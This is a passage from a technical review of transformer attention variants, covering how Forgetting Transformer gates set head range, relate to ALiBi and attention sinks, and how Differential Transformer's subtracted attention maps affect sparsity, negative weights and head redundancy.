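| Product of gates, F | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bias, D | −2.77 | −2.08 | −1.39 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Weight without gates | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Weight with gates | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

B gains a little because BOS, its main competitor, is two positions further back and loses more.

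If ten more tokens, each with a logit of 0, sit between C and the query, B is 12 positions back and the gates divide its exponential by 4,096. Its weight falls to 0.002, whereas without gates it would still be 0.50. Half of the attention goes to the current token and a quarter to the one before it. B would need a logit of about 9 instead of 3 to get half of the attention, plus another 0.69 for every further token of distance, so a head that forgets this fast cannot copy from far away even when its query and key match well.

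A slower head with gates of 0.99 would avoid this problem, since B would keep 89% of its strength over the same 12 positions. Because the gates depend on the text, a head could in principle hold them near 1 through a passage and drop them at the start of a new document.

### A constant gate is ALiBi

If a head's gate is the same number e⁻ᵐ at every position, the bias becomes

Dᵢⱼ = −m(i − j)

This is a penalty proportional to distance, the same one that ALiBi (attention with linear biases), a 2021 method of encoding position, adds to the logits. ALiBi fixes each head's slope m before training. Lin, He and colleagues note the equivalence, and both *Group Representational Position Encoding* (2025) and *Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers* (2025) derive it.

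ALiBi models therefore had short-range and long-range heads by design. The 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, has slopes from 0.71 down to 0.004, which correspond to constant gates from 0.49 to 0.996. The head with the steepest slope is close to the one in the example.

In such heads, distant tokens can disappear completely. Softmax weights are never zero in exact arithmetic, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision, so a small enough exponential becomes exactly zero. In *When Attention Goes Blind*, Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) calculated when this happens if all content logits are 0. The steepest head in that BLOOM model loses all tokens 124 or more positions back, while the flattest loses only those 22,358 or more back. The zeros they measured in three pretrained models closely followed the calculated pattern. The same should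 happen in FoX, because its biases add up in the same way.

A model also seems to need some long-range heads. Schröder and colleagues trained models with 148 million parameters and found that steepening the slopes, which makes the heads' attention fall off faster with distance, raised validation loss from 2.846 to 2.994.

Unlike ALiBi, FoX computes its gates from the text. Lin, He and colleagues compared three kinds of gate in 360-million-parameter models: gates computed from the hidden state, learned gates that were the same at every token, and fixed gates. Gates computed from the hidden state gave the lowest loss, whichever range of starting values they tried for the others.

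### Why FoX needs no separate position encoding

If queries and keys depend only on content, a query gives two copies of the same token the same logit, wherever they are. Most current models fix this with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the logit varies with the distance between query and key. In FoX, the forget gates between the two copies already give the nearer one more weight.

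Forget gates nearly remove the need for RoPE. A standard Llama-style transformer with 360 million parameters had a perplexity of 29.30 without RoPE and 7.49 with it. Replacing RoPE with forget gates gave 7.25, and using both gave 7.19.

Later experiments gave mostly similar results. Shin trained FoX at three sizes between 50 and 369 million parameters, and removing RoPE raised the loss by 0.007 to 0.010 nats at each size. In *Selective Rotary Position Embedding*, Movahedi, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) found hardly any difference at 370 million parameters. Removing RoPE raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 25.29 to 25.52 and average accuracy on other tasks from 45.1% to 45.3%.

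The gates probably don't supply exact token order. The bias for the previous token is never higher than the bias for the current one, so if content gives the two tokens equal logits, the previous token gets at most half of the attention. With a constant gate f and a long text of equal logits, it gets f(1 − f), which is never more than a quarter. A previous-token head that gives nearly all its attention to one position needs another source of position information, such as RoPE, content logits that happen to encode position, or token shift, which blends each token's key with the one before it.

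Shin's own design offers some support for this explanation. It keeps the forget gate, drops RoPE, and adds to each logit a second term that includes a rotation computed from the tokens between the query and the key. At 50 million parameters, this lowered the loss by 0.031 nats compared with FoX without RoPE. Removing only the rotation raised the loss by 0.014 nats. The second term is tiny beyond about 128 tokens, which suggests that it tracks the order of nearby tokens while the forget gate handles longer distances.

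### Most heads in a trained FoX model are short-range

When a head's forget gates reduce a distant token's attention weight to almost zero, the computation for that token is wasted. *Adaptive Computation Pruning for the Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rule for skipping it safely. The amount skipped in each head also indicates the head's range.

Let U be a number that no content logit exceeds in absolute size. The softmax denominator always includes the current token, which has a bias of 0, so it is at least exp(sᵢᵢ). This limits the weight on any position j:

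aᵢⱼ ≤ exp(sᵢⱼ − sᵢᵢ + Dᵢⱼ) ≤ exp(2U + Dᵢⱼ)

The rule skips position j when Dᵢⱼ is below the threshold

δ = −2U − log L + log ε

Here L is the number of tokens in the context and ε is a small tolerance, which Lin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues set to about 0.000045. Substituting the threshold into the limit shows that each skipped weight is below ε/L. At most L weights are skipped, so they sum to less than ε. The program works on blocks of positions and skips a block only if every entry in it falls below the threshold.

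These models normalise their queries and keys, so U can be calculated from a few learned scale factors. If those factors were all 1, U would be 8 for a head with 64 entries per key, and the threshold for a 4,096-token context would be −34.3. A head with constant gates of 0.5 would pass this threshold after 50 tokens, and one with gates of 0.99 after about 3,400. A head with gates of 0.999 would not pass it within the context.

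In models of 125 to 760 million parameters with contexts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the rule removed about 70% of the computation in the attention operation and made training 10% to 35% faster. Loss at each position was almost identical with and without pruning, and scores on other tasks differed only slightly.

Lin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues also measured how much computation the rule removed from each head in a 760-million-parameter model with a 4,000-token context. The distribution had two peaks, with most heads either "local", losing most of their computation, or "global", losing little or none. Local heads were the majority. Every head in the first two layers was local, while the distribution in the other layers resembled that of the whole model.

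Training must have produced this division, because nothing in the design imposes it. In FoX, b_f starts at zero, which puts the gates around 0.5, so every head begins with a short range and the global heads had to learn to keep their gates open. When Lin, He and colleagues used the same starting value for gates that could not respond to the text, the models performed extremely poorly.

The 70% figure also gives a lower limit on map sparsity. A forget gate near zero makes part of the attention map nearly zero, whereas an output gate near zero leaves the map unchanged. With a 4,096-token context, every skipped weight is below about 0.00000001, so roughly 70% of the map falls below even that very strict threshold. Neither study of FoX reports the corresponding share for a standard transformer, so we can't tell from this figure how much sparser FoX maps are.

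### Range is not function

In FoX, the gates alone set an upper limit on how far back a head can read, and this limit can be calculated without looking at queries or keys. For a standard head, a researcher has to record attention maps on many texts to find out how far back it reads. The limit makes "local" a more informative label than "global", because a local head cannot read distant text, while a global head with all its gates at 1 could still use its content logits to attend only to the last few tokens.

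Neither label identifies a head's function. A local head can have a fairly wide window, so it isn't necessarily a previous-token head. If the window has a fixed length in a 4,096-token context, the rule can remove 90% of the head's computation and still leave a window of about 210 tokens. A head with that window could attend to the previous token, the start of the current sentence or the last verb. It could also be an induction head for repetitions that occur close together, as the five-token example shows. The gate also doesn't directly affect the OV circuit, so you can't tell from the gate what the head writes.

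The two all-local layers fit the pattern in standard transformers, where previous-token heads come before the induction heads that depend on them. Long-distance copying cannot happen in the first two layers of that model, so any long-range induction or retrieval heads must be in the third layer or later. But nobody has scored the heads in either study for prefix matching or previous-token attention, and the per-head count comes from a single model. The counts are also averages over a large sample of text, so they could miss heads whose range changes between passages.

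### Separating the forget gate from the rest of the Pro model

All the evidence about individual heads comes from a version of FoX called Pro, which also has output gates, normalises queries, keys and each head's output, and applies token shift to keys and values. Shifting the keys is close to the change that let Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models develop in-context learning, so previous-token heads may be less necessary in Pro.

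Lin, He and colleagues measured how each addition affected perplexity in 360-million-parameter models. They added them one at a time to a standard transformer, in the order shown, and also removed them one at a time from the full Pro model. Perplexity was 7.49 for the standard transformer and 6.62 for the Pro model.

| Component | Fall in perplexity when added | Rise when removed from the Pro model |
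|---|---|---|
| Forget gate, in place of RoPE | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Normalised queries and keys | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Output gate | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Normalised head outputs | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Token shift on keys and values | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The forget gate accounts for a little over a quarter of the total improvement. Each component helps by about the same amount in both tests, so the output gate and the forget gate do not seem to substitute for each other.

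Removing the forget gate from the Pro model without putting RoPE back gave a perplexity of 7.40, much worse than 6.62 but far better than the 29.30 of a standard transformer without RoPE. The other Pro components must therefore supply a good deal of information about position. Token shift is the most likely source because it is the only one that mixes neighbouring tokens, though it was not tested separately.

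These comparisons measure prediction and don't show which component produces the split between local and global heads. Token shift could do some of what would otherwise require very short-range heads, while output gates might let a long-range head suppress its output when that output isn't useful. The simplest check would be to repeat the count in a FoX model with forget gates but without the other additions.

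The gain from forget gates also grew with the length of the training context and shrank as models became larger in Lin, He and colleagues' experiments. With a 2,048-token context and 340 million parameters, FoX without the Pro additions had no clear advantage over a standard transformer except on texts longer than those in training. At the same context length, however, Shin found that adding forget gates to a transformer with RoPE lowered the loss slightly, by 0.008 to 0.014 nats. The largest FoX model with results reported in these studies has 760 million parameters, so it is uncertain how much forget gates would help a model of current size, or whether its heads would divide in the same way.

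### Attention sinks under a forget gate

The weights in a FoX head still sum to 1, so a forget gate cannot by itself bring the head's output to zero. It can even make a near-zero output harder to reach, because heads usually produce one by attending to the first token, which is always the furthest away and so can lose the most weight to the gate.

In the five-token example with no match and a BOS value of size 0.1, a standard head puts 65% of its attention on BOS and writes a vector of size 0.19. With gates of 0.5, BOS's share falls to 20% and the head writes a vector of size 0.49. A longer text doesn't make the output small, because the gated head cannot spread its attention over many tokens. With equal logits and values of size 1, its output has a size of about 0.58 however long the context is, compared with 0.01 for a standard head over 8,192 positions.

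An output gate should therefore help local heads more than standard heads. This fits the ablation results, where the output gate lowered perplexity even with the forget gate in place. Without an output gate, a local head might put its unneeded attention on a nearby token with a small value vector, such as a punctuation mark. Global heads could still use the first token (BOS) for this. With forget gates of 0.999, BOS keeps 1.7% of its unnormalized attention weight after 4,096 tokens, and raising its logit by about 4 would offset the loss.

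These are predictions from the formula. Neither Lin, He and colleagues nor Lin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues report first-token attention or massive activations, and the nearest evidence comes from ALiBi. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) proves that an ALiBi model has no first-token sink on a text that repeats one token. On such a text the content logits are all equal, so the weights depend only on distance and the first token gets the least. The same argument applies to FoX without token shift, because identical tokens produce identical gates.

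*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), though, reviews earlier work that reports sinks under ALiBi on ordinary text. When a text repeats a single token, nothing makes the first one distinctive, and models with RoPE, such as Mistral-7B, also have no sink on such texts. If sinks occur under a fixed distance penalty, they could well occur under a learned one, at least in heads with gates close to 1. Testing this would require a FoX model without output gates, because output gates alone largely remove sinks in Qiu and colleagues' models.

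## Differential attention: what subtracting one map from another does

A softmax head can only add value vectors, because its attention weights are all positive. Output gates and forget gates shrink some contributions but leave every attention weight positive. In differential attention, each head computes two softmax maps and subtracts λ times the second from the first, so a token's weight can be zero or negative.

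Ye, Dong and colleagues (2024) proposed the design in *Differential Transformer* and published a revised version in January 2026. The two versions, V1 and V2, handle λ and the size of a head's output differently. The independent studies of trained models described below all cover V1.

### Two maps, one set of values

At each position, a V1 head computes two queries and two keys. The first query and key produce one softmax map, with weights aᵢⱼ, and the second pair produces another, with weights bᵢⱼ. The head then reads with the difference:

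wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − λ bᵢⱼ

rᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

Both maps apply to the same values. The value vectors are twice as wide as the queries and keys, and the model has half as many heads as a standard transformer, which keeps the number of parameters about the same.

In the five-token example, suppose the second map comes from logits of 2 for BOS and 0 for every other token. It has the first map's preference for BOS but ignores the match with B. With λ at 0.3, the weights are:

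| | BOS | A | B | C | A (query) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Second map | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.7 |

BOS loses most of its weight, while B barely changes. Each softmax row sums to 1, so the difference sums to 1 − λ, which is 0.7 here.

In V1, all the heads in a layer share one λ, which is the same at every token. The model computes it from four learned vectors and a constant:

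λ = exp(λ_q1 · λ_k1) − exp(λ_q2 · λ_k2) + λ_init

λ starts at λ_init, which depends on the layer number l:

λ_init = 0.8 − 0.6 exp(−0.3(l − 1))

λ starts at 0.2 in the first layer, 0.36 in the second and 0.76 in the tenth. Training can then raise or lower it without limit.

The starting value seems to matter little. In 1.4-billion-parameter models, *Differential Transformer* reports a loss of 3.062 with this schedule, 3.065 when λ starts at 0.8 in every layer and 3.066 when it starts at 0.5. Making λ learnable matters more. In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) trained their own 400-million-parameter V1 model on about 30 billion tokens, because the original weights were not public. When they held λ fixed, training became less stable and the loss rose.

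After the subtraction, V1 rescales each head's output separately to a root mean square of 1, then multiplies it by 1 − λ_init. The total weight of 0.7 in the example therefore does not affect the size of the head's output, and only the ratios among the weights matter. Subtraction raises the ratio of B's weight to BOS's from 2.7 to 13.

The normalisation also prevents a V1 head from shrinking its output to near zero before W_O is applied. If B no longer matches, the first map becomes identical to the second, and the difference is 0.7 times either one. Normalising removes that factor, so the head writes in the same direction as a standard head with 65% of its attention on BOS. Giving BOS a small value vector doesn't shrink the output much, because the normalisation enlarges whatever is left. The head can still write very little if W_O maps the result to a small vector, but a standard head can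 do that too.

Removing this normalisation from V1 nevertheless raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss from 3.062 to 3.122, which is worse than the standard transformer's 3.087. Adding the same normalisation to a standard transformer with equally few heads lowered its loss only from 3.088 to 3.086, so the normalisation alone doesn't explain V1's advantage.

That advantage looks large in the original experiments. Ye and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that a V1 model with 6.8 billion parameters matches a standard transformer with 11 billion. Independent experiments found smaller gains. Kong and colleagues' model averaged 42.9% over 11 benchmarks, compared with 42.4% for a standard transformer trained on the same data. In *Integral Transformer*, Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) tested 1.2-billion-parameter models on eight benchmarks. The model with differential attention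 in only the upper half of its layers averaged 47.6%, compared with 47.2% for the standard transformer. Benchmark accuracy is noisy for models this small, so these results neither contradict nor confirm the loss curves.

### The noise-cancelling analogy

Ye and colleagues compare the subtraction to noise-cancelling headphones and to the differential amplifier, a circuit that outputs the difference between two signals and so cancels any interference common to both. In an attention head, the interference is what they call attention noise, the attention that softmax gives to irrelevant tokens.

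The analogy holds only if the two maps share their noise but not their signal. The example meets this condition because its two sets of logits differ only at B. With λ at 0.374, the weights on BOS, C and both copies of A would be exactly zero, and B would keep a weight of 0.63. If the second map had also put a high weight on B, subtracting it would have reduced B's weight too. Neither the architecture nor the training objective requires the second map to leave out the signal.

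Kong and colleagues tested whether trained maps behave this way by comparing the two maps in each head, using correlation and two measures of distance. The maps were very similar over all tokens but agreed much less on the 5% of tokens with the most attention, which roughly fits the analogy. The treatment of BOS remains unclear. A token with as much attention as a typical sink would be in that top 5%, so in most heads BOS may not be the shared noise it is in the example.

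Subtraction also lets a head give a token almost no weight with a smaller gap between logits. In the example, a single softmax map would need a gap of 4.6 between B and A to match the ratio that the difference achieves with a gap of 3.

Measurements of the logits fit this account. In the original paper's models with about 3 billion parameters, the largest attention logit was 318 in the standard transformer and 39 in V1. The largest hidden-state value also fell, from 3,609 to 1,688, but this is still more than a thousand times the median, so V1 reduces massive activations without removing them.

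In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Ye and colleagues describe differential attention as sparse in the forward pass and dense in the backward pass, which computes gradients. A softmax weight a changes with its own logit at a rate of a(1 − a), which is close to zero when a is close to 0 or 1, so a very concentrated map passes little gradient back to its queries and keys. In differential attention, a token's combined weight can be near zero while its weight in each map is still several per cent, so both maps can still pass gradient back through that token's weights.

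### Why two measurements of sparsity disagree

*Differential Transformer* says that subtraction makes attention patterns "much sparser". Its main numerical evidence comes from a retrieval test that measured where attention went. When the answer was at the end of the context, the normalised attention score for the answer was 0.40 in V1 and 0.09 in the standard transformer. The score for irrelevant text was 0.01 in V1 and 0.49 in the standard transformer.

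Kong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by counting near-zero weights, those with an absolute value below a threshold. Their V1 model had fewer of them than a standard transformer in all but the bottom layers. Its entropy, computed from absolute weights rescaled to sum to 1, was also generally higher. A substantial share of its weights were negative.

Both results can be correct because they measure different things. The retrieval test measures how much attention reaches the relevant text compared with everything else. A head can do well on that measure while giving many tokens small positive and negative weights. If the 0.01 total adds signed weights, they can cancel even when none of them is close to zero.

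The size of λ makes a difference too. In the five-token example, raising λ with both maps fixed first makes the combined map sparser and then makes it less sparse:

| λ | BOS | B | Each other token | Weights below 0.01 in size | Entropy of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0 of 5 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.006 | 3 of 5 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | −0.28 | 0.59 | −0.04 | 0 of 5 | 1.04 |

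At λ = 0.3, the subtraction nearly cancels the noise. At 0.8, it subtracts too much, and BOS gets a negative weight that is the second largest in the map by magnitude. V1 starts λ at 0.2 in the first layer and close to 0.8 in the deep layers, which could be why Kong and colleagues found the bottom layers to be an exception. They also found that negative weights generally become larger relative to positive ones in higher layers. The explanation for the exception is a guess, because training adapts the maps to λ and can move λ away from its starting value.

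Attention sinks distort the comparison further, because a standard head that puts most of its weight on BOS has a very sparse, low-entropy map without selecting any relevant token. If differential attention moves some of that weight to meaningful tokens, the map becomes less sparse by either measure. Kobyzev and colleagues observed such a shift in their 1.2-billion-parameter models, where the standard transformer gave most attention to special tokens and punctuation, while V1 gave more to words and numbers.

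Kobyzev and colleagues also report higher entropy for V1 than for a standard transformer, but their method can't settle the dispute. Entropy can't be computed from negative weights, so they subtract the smallest weight in a row from every weight and then rescale the row to sum to 1. Suppose a row of 1,000 tokens has one weight of 0.6, one of −0.1 and the rest 0. Subtracting −0.1 gives each of the 998 tokens with zero weight a weight of 0.1. The entropy is then 6.90 nats, almost the maximum of 6.91, although the head attends to only two tokens. Kong and colleagues compute entropy from absolute values, which would give 0.41 nats for this row. Their count of near-zero weights is therefore the better evidence, though it comes from one small model.

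Ye and colleagues have since weakened their claim, writing in their post on V2 that differential attention reaches a sparsity "comparable to the baseline" with smaller logits. The difference between two softmax weights is exactly zero only by coincidence, so producing true zeros requires another step. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) adds a threshold that discards low scores and reports more than 99% exact zeros and no attention sinks.

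### What a negative weight can do

A weight close to zero leaves a token's value out of the head's output, while a negative weight subtracts it. Kong and colleagues illustrate this with indirect-object identification, a standard test in interpretability research. Given a typical prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to predict "Mary" rather than the subject, "John".

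Suppose a head copies whatever it attends to, with a weight of 0.6 on Mary and 0.2 on John, the wrong answer. It raises the next-token logits of both names. Reducing John's weight to 0.01 nearly eliminates the increase in John's logit, while a weight of −0.2 makes the head lower that logit.

The subtraction also removes some of what the two names have in common. Write n for the part of the value vector that both names share, and m and j for the parts specific to Mary and John. The output is then

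0.6(n + m) − 0.2(n + j) = 0.4n + 0.6m − 0.2j

Subtracting the second map increases the share of the head's output that distinguishes Mary from John. A standard head can't do this, because its attention weights are all positive and an OV circuit that copies Mary will normally copy John too.

In Kong and colleagues' examples, the differential model gives John a negative weight where the standard model gives the name a high positive one. The differential model also gives negative weights to the non-literal expressions in sarcastic sentences. These are individual attention maps, and the paper does not report setting the negative weights to zero and checking whether the model's preference for Mary shrinks, which would help show whether the model relies on them.

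Two standard heads could together produce the same output as differential attention if they shared their values and had output matrices that were negatives of each other, as Ye and colleagues point out in the V2 post. They assume that training rarely produces this arrangement because two sets of parameters would have to become exact opposites. Differential attention builds it in, so its benefit would come mainly from making such pairs easier to learn.

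Kong and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence for negative weights, but their results can't show that a model needs them. Their method, DEX, takes a trained softmax model and subtracts a learned linear transformation of a head's output from that output. It improved a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by an average of 4.0 points across 11 benchmarks. But because the subtraction is linear, it can be folded into the head's output matrix, leaving an ordinary softmax head with different parameters and positive weights.

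The largest improvement came on WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, where accuracy rose from 37.5% to 63.5%. Kong and colleagues attribute this to modelling negative relevance for the wrong noun. Another possible explanation is that the model changed its default answer. Many other models in their tables score exactly 36.5% on this two-choice test, and 36.5 and 63.5 add up to 100, which is consistent with some models nearly always giving one answer and the DEX model nearly always giving the other.

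### Whether subtraction removes too much

Kobyzev and colleagues argue that differential attention removes too much attention from special tokens. They cite earlier studies in which language models got worse after losing access to their first tokens. In their 125-million-parameter V1 model, an average of 41% of the weights on BOS were negative across layers, which they interpret as the model aggressively eliminating attention to BOS.

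A token with a negative weight still affects the head's output, though. With λ at 0.8 in the five-token example, BOS has a weight of −0.28, so its value affects the weighted sum more than it did at 0.24. The earlier studies also concern models that had learned to use sinks during training. Removing the sink from such a model can harm it in ways that wouldn't affect a model that never depended on one. Qiu and colleagues' gated models, for example, predict well with almost no sink.

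Kobyzev and colleagues propose an alternative, the Integral Transformer, which keeps every weight positive. It treats noise as random variation in the logits instead of a pattern shared by two maps. To reduce this noise, each head splits its queries and keys into S pieces, computes a logit from each piece and applies softmax to the average. With eight pieces, the Integral Transformer scored 48.9% on the eight benchmarks at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with 47.6% for differential attention and 47.2% for the standard transformer.

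It is doubtful that averaging explains this result. The dot products of the pieces add up to the dot product of the whole vectors. If d is the number of entries in the whole key, each piece has d/S entries, and the averaged logit is

(1/S) Σₛ (qᵢˢ · kⱼˢ) / √(d/S) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √(Sd)

This is the logit of a standard head divided by √S, or by about 2.8 for eight pieces. Training could undo the change by making the queries and keys larger. The remaining differences from a standard transformer are the scale at which training starts and possibly the rotary position embedding, if it acts on each piece separately. Either difference might affect accuracy without showing whether negative weights discard useful information.

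The objection could still be right in some layers. λ in V1 is the same for every token and every head in a layer, so a value that cancels noise well for one token or head may subtract too much for another. In the five-token example, the ideal λ is 0.374 when B matches but 1 when nothing matches, because the two maps are then identical and the head should write nothing.

### Version 2: a λ for every token and head

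V2 computes λ separately for each token and head, from the hidden state at the reading position:

λᵢ = σ(w · xᵢ)

Here w is the head's learned vector, and the sigmoid keeps λ between 0 and 1. The two maps now come from two queries that share the same keys and values, which Ye and colleagues found essential for stable training. V2 has twice as many query heads as a standard transformer but stores the same number of keys and values, so it generates text about as fast. V1 can be slower because it has to load its stored values twice.

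V2's other major change is to drop the normalisation of each head. If a V1 head spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens, its weighted sum can be so small that normalisation has to multiply it by about 90 to bring its size back to 1. Ye and colleagues report that this led to massive gradients and numerical instability in large training runs. Late in training, V1's gradients grew more than a standard transformer's, especially at high learning rates. Without the normalisation, they stayed at a level similar to the standard transformer's.

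Removing that step also lets a head fall silent. When the two maps are identical, the output is

rᵢ = (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

This is a standard head multiplied by a headwise output gate of 1 − λᵢ. The output can approach zero as λᵢ approaches 1. Its maximum size is √2, which a head approaches when each map attends to a different single token and λᵢ is close to 1.

Like the sink logit in gpt-oss, this implicit gate can also respond directly to a match. In the earlier example, with λ still at 0.9, the two maps are the same if nothing matches, and the head writes a vector of size 0.07. If B matches, only the first map changes, and the size rises to 0.68. This works only if the match doesn't affect the second map, which is also the assumption behind the noise-cancelling analogy.

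Ye and colleagues say that letting a head write nothing makes training more stable and helps eliminate attention sinks. The claim about sinks is plausible, since output gates have the same effect, but the post gives no measurements of first-token attention in V2. Anyone measuring it would also have to specify which map they measured. If both maps put most of their attention on BOS and λ is close to 1, the combined map has almost no sink and the head writes almost nothing, but each softmax map still has a sink.

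Normalisation doesn't always encourage sinks, either. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) adds a similar normalisation after each head of a standard softmax transformer with 152 million parameters, and reports that this significantly reduces sinks. This may be because attending to a token with a small value vector no longer produces a small output, which makes a sink less useful to the head. V2 would then reduce sinks for a different reason, because it gives the head another way to output nothing.

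The stability claim has some indirect support. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) reports that V1 failed to train properly at the largest scale tested. Limiting λ with a sigmoid did not fix the failure when the rest of V1 was left unchanged. At 354 million parameters, the same change gave results within 0.8 percentage points of V1's. So if V2 is more stable at scale, it is probably because of one of its other changes, such as dropping the normalisation. The experiment did not test V2 as a whole.

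Ablations by Ye and colleagues suggest that λ is still useful in V2. When they removed it, so that the head subtracted the full second map, outputs were too small at the start of training and the final loss was higher. Removing the sigmoid also raised the loss and made training less stable. A standard transformer with 1.5 times as many heads, which has the same number of parameters as V2, also had a higher training loss than V2, so the extra query parameters alone don't explain the improvement.

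These findings come from an interim report by the developers. Ye and colleagues trained dense models and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. After a trillion training tokens, they saw a loss 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the standard transformer's, fewer spikes in loss and gradients, and smaller activation outliers. The post gives no figures for the spikes or outliers. The runs were still in progress in January 2026, and they promised "a more formal report" once they had finished and evaluated the runs. It does not seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

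## Differential attention: how the heads divide the work

Many heads in a standard transformer do similar things. If this is partly because they attend to the same irrelevant tokens, subtracting that attention should make them less similar. Kong and colleagues tested this on their 400-million-parameter V1 model and found less redundancy among its heads than in a standard transformer. They measured how much heads overlap and how much each one matters, but didn't score any head for previous-token attention, induction or retrieval.

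### Three measures of redundancy

Cosine distance compares two heads' attention maps. If u and v are the weights of the two maps, each written out as one long list, the distance is

1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For softmax maps, the distance between two heads is 0 if their maps are identical and 1 if they never attend to the same token. The average distance over all pairs of heads in a layer was clearly larger in V1 than in the standard transformer.

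V1's heads are also fewer and wider, which could reduce overlap without any subtraction. So Kong and colleagues tested a standard transformer with half the heads, each twice as wide. Its maps did not become more distinct the way V1's did.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares what two heads retrieve. Let X and Y hold the two heads' outputs, with one row per token, after subtracting each head's average output. In its usual linear form,

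CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if one head's outputs are a rotated or rescaled copy of the other's, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It was lower between V1's heads.

The third measure, head importance, comes from research on pruning, which removes the parts of a network that matter least. It estimates how much the model's loss would change without a given head. Kong and colleagues divided each head's score by the highest score in its layer, then sorted the results. Importance was spread more evenly across heads in V1 than in a standard layer, which depended more on its top few heads.

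All three comparisons appear as plots without summary numbers, and results for the control with fewer, wider heads appear only for the attention maps. Head importance might look more even in V1 partly because each layer has fewer heads.

### Less redundancy is not the same as more specialisation

A shared attention sink can make heads with different functions look redundant. Suppose two softmax heads process the five-token sequence, one with B as its target and the other with C. Each has a logit of 4 for BOS, 3 for its target and 0 for everything else. Both put 70% of their attention on BOS and 26% on their target, so the cosine distance between their maps is only 0.11. Subtracting 0.7 times a second map, which has a logit of 4 for BOS and 0 for every other token, from each head's map raises the distance to 0.95, although the heads' targets haven't changed.

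CKA is less affected by this problem because it subtracts the average output, which removes anything a sink contributes equally at every position. The lower CKA is therefore better evidence that V1's heads retrieve different information.

Negative weights also change what a large cosine distance means. If one head has weights of 0.5 on Mary and 0.5 on John, and another has 0.5 on Mary and −0.5 on John, the distance between them is 1 even though they attend to the same tokens. Each head also mixes information about both names, so neither specializes in copying one of them.

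Evenly spread importance is just as ambiguous, because each head might have its own job, or the work might be spread so thinly that no head has a distinct one. Dividing by the highest score also hides how much the heads matter overall, so a layer in which every head matters a lot gives the same flat curve as one in which none matters much. A standard layer with one essential induction head and several idle heads would have very uneven importance, even though its induction head is highly specialised.

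The stage of training may matter too. In the toy model of Sagitova and colleagues, softmax heads start out unspecialised and then align with the hidden signal directions one after another. Kong and colleagues' V1 model had a lower loss than the standard transformer throughout training, so at the same number of tokens it may simply have been further along. Comparing the two models at equal loss would help rule this out.

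A more direct test of specialisation would be to disable each head in turn and see whether performance drops on only one kind of task.

### Whether a pair of maps is one head or two

These measurements treat each pair of maps as a single head, but the two maps within a V1 head closely resemble each other. If each map counted as a head, V1 would contain many near-duplicates. Some of the redundancy may therefore have moved from between heads to within them, where comparing combined maps cannot detect it.

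The reason to treat the pair as one head is that both maps read the same values. In the original five-token example, with λ at 0.3, the first map gives BOS a weight of 0.24 and the second subtracts 0.19. Both weights apply to the same value vector, so if that vector has size 1, a contribution of size 0.05 remains. If the weights applied to two unrelated vectors of size 1, nothing would cancel and the combined contribution would have size 0.31, more than the 0.24 without the subtraction.

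Ye and colleagues tested this in V2 by giving paired queries different keys and values. They describe the results of this and their other ablations in words:

| Alternative | Training loss compared with V2 | Stability compared with V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paired queries use different keys and values | Higher | Much worse |
| No λ, so the full second map is subtracted | Higher | Similar |
| λ without the sigmoid, so it has no limits | Higher | Worse, but better than with different keys and values |
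| Standard transformer with 1.5 times as many heads | Higher | Not reported |

The model in the last row has 1.5 times as many heads, which makes its query and output matrices each 50% larger. This adds as many parameters as V2 does by doubling the query matrices and leaving the output matrices unchanged.

Ye and colleagues assume that a standard transformer with twice as many heads would rarely learn exactly opposite output matrices, W and −W, for two of them, but even a model that did would not have learned V2. Such a pair would subtract the full second attention map, as in the version without λ, which did worse than V2. A fixed λ would need W and −λW, and no pair of fixed matrices can reproduce a λ that changes from token to token, as V2's does.

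None of the four alternatives has twice as many ordinary heads, so the assumption about training is still untested. Ye and colleagues also make a practical argument that doesn't depend on lower loss. If a model with twice as many heads would learn to subtract anyway, building the subtraction in saves half of its output matrices, or about a quarter of the attention layer's parameters.

In V1, λ is the same at every token, so if each head's output weren't normalised, a pair would just be two ordinary heads with output matrices W and −λW. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models*, describe differential attention as a special case of talking-heads attention, a 2020 method that mixes the heads' maps using learned weights. They argue that any such linear mixture tends to revert to standard attention. The mixing weights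 multiply another learned matrix, and over one small training step the change in the product is roughly the sum of the changes in its two factors, so the model updates much as if it had a single ordinary matrix.

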